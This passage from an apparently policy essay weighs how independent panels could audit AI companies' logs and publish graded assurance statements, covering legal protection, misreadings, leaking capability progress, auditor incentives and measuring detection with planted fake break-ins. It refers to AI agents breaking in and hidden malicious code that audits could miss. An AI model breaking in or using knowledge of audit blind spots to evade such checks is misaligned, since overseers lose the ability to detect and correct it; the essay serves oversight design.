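| The panel may issue a final statement and reasons | Turn a dismissal into unexplained silence |
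| The company covers legal costs for statements made in good faith | Frighten the panel with an expensive lawsuit |

Brundage and colleagues would add legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. A statute would be firmer than a contract because the company couldn't negotiate it away at renewal. Even with these terms, a government secrecy order would override the contract, and a panel that received one would be in the same position as a canary publisher.

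### Would the statements do more harm than good?

Readers may take "no indication of unauthorised entry" to mean that a company's AI is safe, much as Ceres feared that limited assurance on climate data would give false comfort. The accord suggests that such misreadings could start before any review takes place. The day after the signing was announced, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the promised controls and audits "should give people more confidence" that each company's technology would work as intended, as The Western Journal reported. The auditors will also be checking whether the controls work as intended, and a control can do that but still miss a danger it was not designed to catch. A panel could reduce misreadings, though not prevent them all, by printing all four grades in every statement, since Low and Boo found that less informed readers could tell two levels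 apart when each report described both. It could also require the company to quote its statements only in full.

The statements could help attackers, since anyone who has hidden malicious code would learn from a clean statement that the search missed it. The panel can describe its methods in general terms, but that makes them harder for readers to judge. It seems reasonable for the panel to publish what kind of search it ran and how well that search performs in tests, and to keep the search terms secret.

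The panel's statements could also alert rivals to a company's progress. If the panel regularly stated that no model could do a skilled researcher's job and then stopped, competitors would learn that the company had probably made a breakthrough, and some might race to match it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence on AI research. Because a change in a statement can leak a result, just as a trial's stopping rules do, a panel should prefer to make statements about problems whose discovery would reveal little about capability, which is usually true of an agent's break-in.

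A panel that worked with all six companies in the accord could issue one joint statement, but this would hide which company had a problem only if all six agreed beforehand to stay silent. Without that agreement, suspicion would at first fall on all six if the panel stopped issuing the statement. The five unaffected companies would have good reason to deny the problem individually, as Meta and Google did over the British notice, and readers would soon identify the sixth. An agreement to stay silent would prevent this, but it would also leave the companies' customers without a warning.

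A panel that has issued eight clean statements in a row will feel pressure to issue a ninth. The company can cut off the panel's access or decline to renew its contract. Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Long terms and pooled funding would help, and Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The graded scale also helps, because moving from A to B over a missing log is easier than replacing a clean statement with an accusation.

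Poor tests may be harder to overcome than poor incentives. METR has found that AI capabilities are getting harder to measure, and Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". A panel can't fix poor tests by being honest, but it can measure how well its checks work. An outside team could plant 20 fake break-ins in the logs and let the panel publish how many it found. If it found 18, its estimated detection rate for that kind of break-in would be 90%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. The planted cases would resemble break-ins that someone had already imagined, so the score would probably overstate how well the panel detects new kinds.

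Finally, investors might overreact, as they may have done when Super Micro's auditor resigned. A panel that caused a similar fall in a company's shares over one refused log might hesitate to lower a grade again. It could publish on fixed dates outside trading hours and ban its members from trading, which would at least prevent anyone from profiting early. Issuing Bs fairly often would also make each one less surprising. But the market reaction gives companies a reason to cooperate. If a downgrade from A to B reduced a $500 billion company's value by 1%, the loss would be $5 billion, over a thousand times the largest single fine under Illinois's law. If Bs became so routine that investors ignored them, refusing access would cost the company almost nothing.
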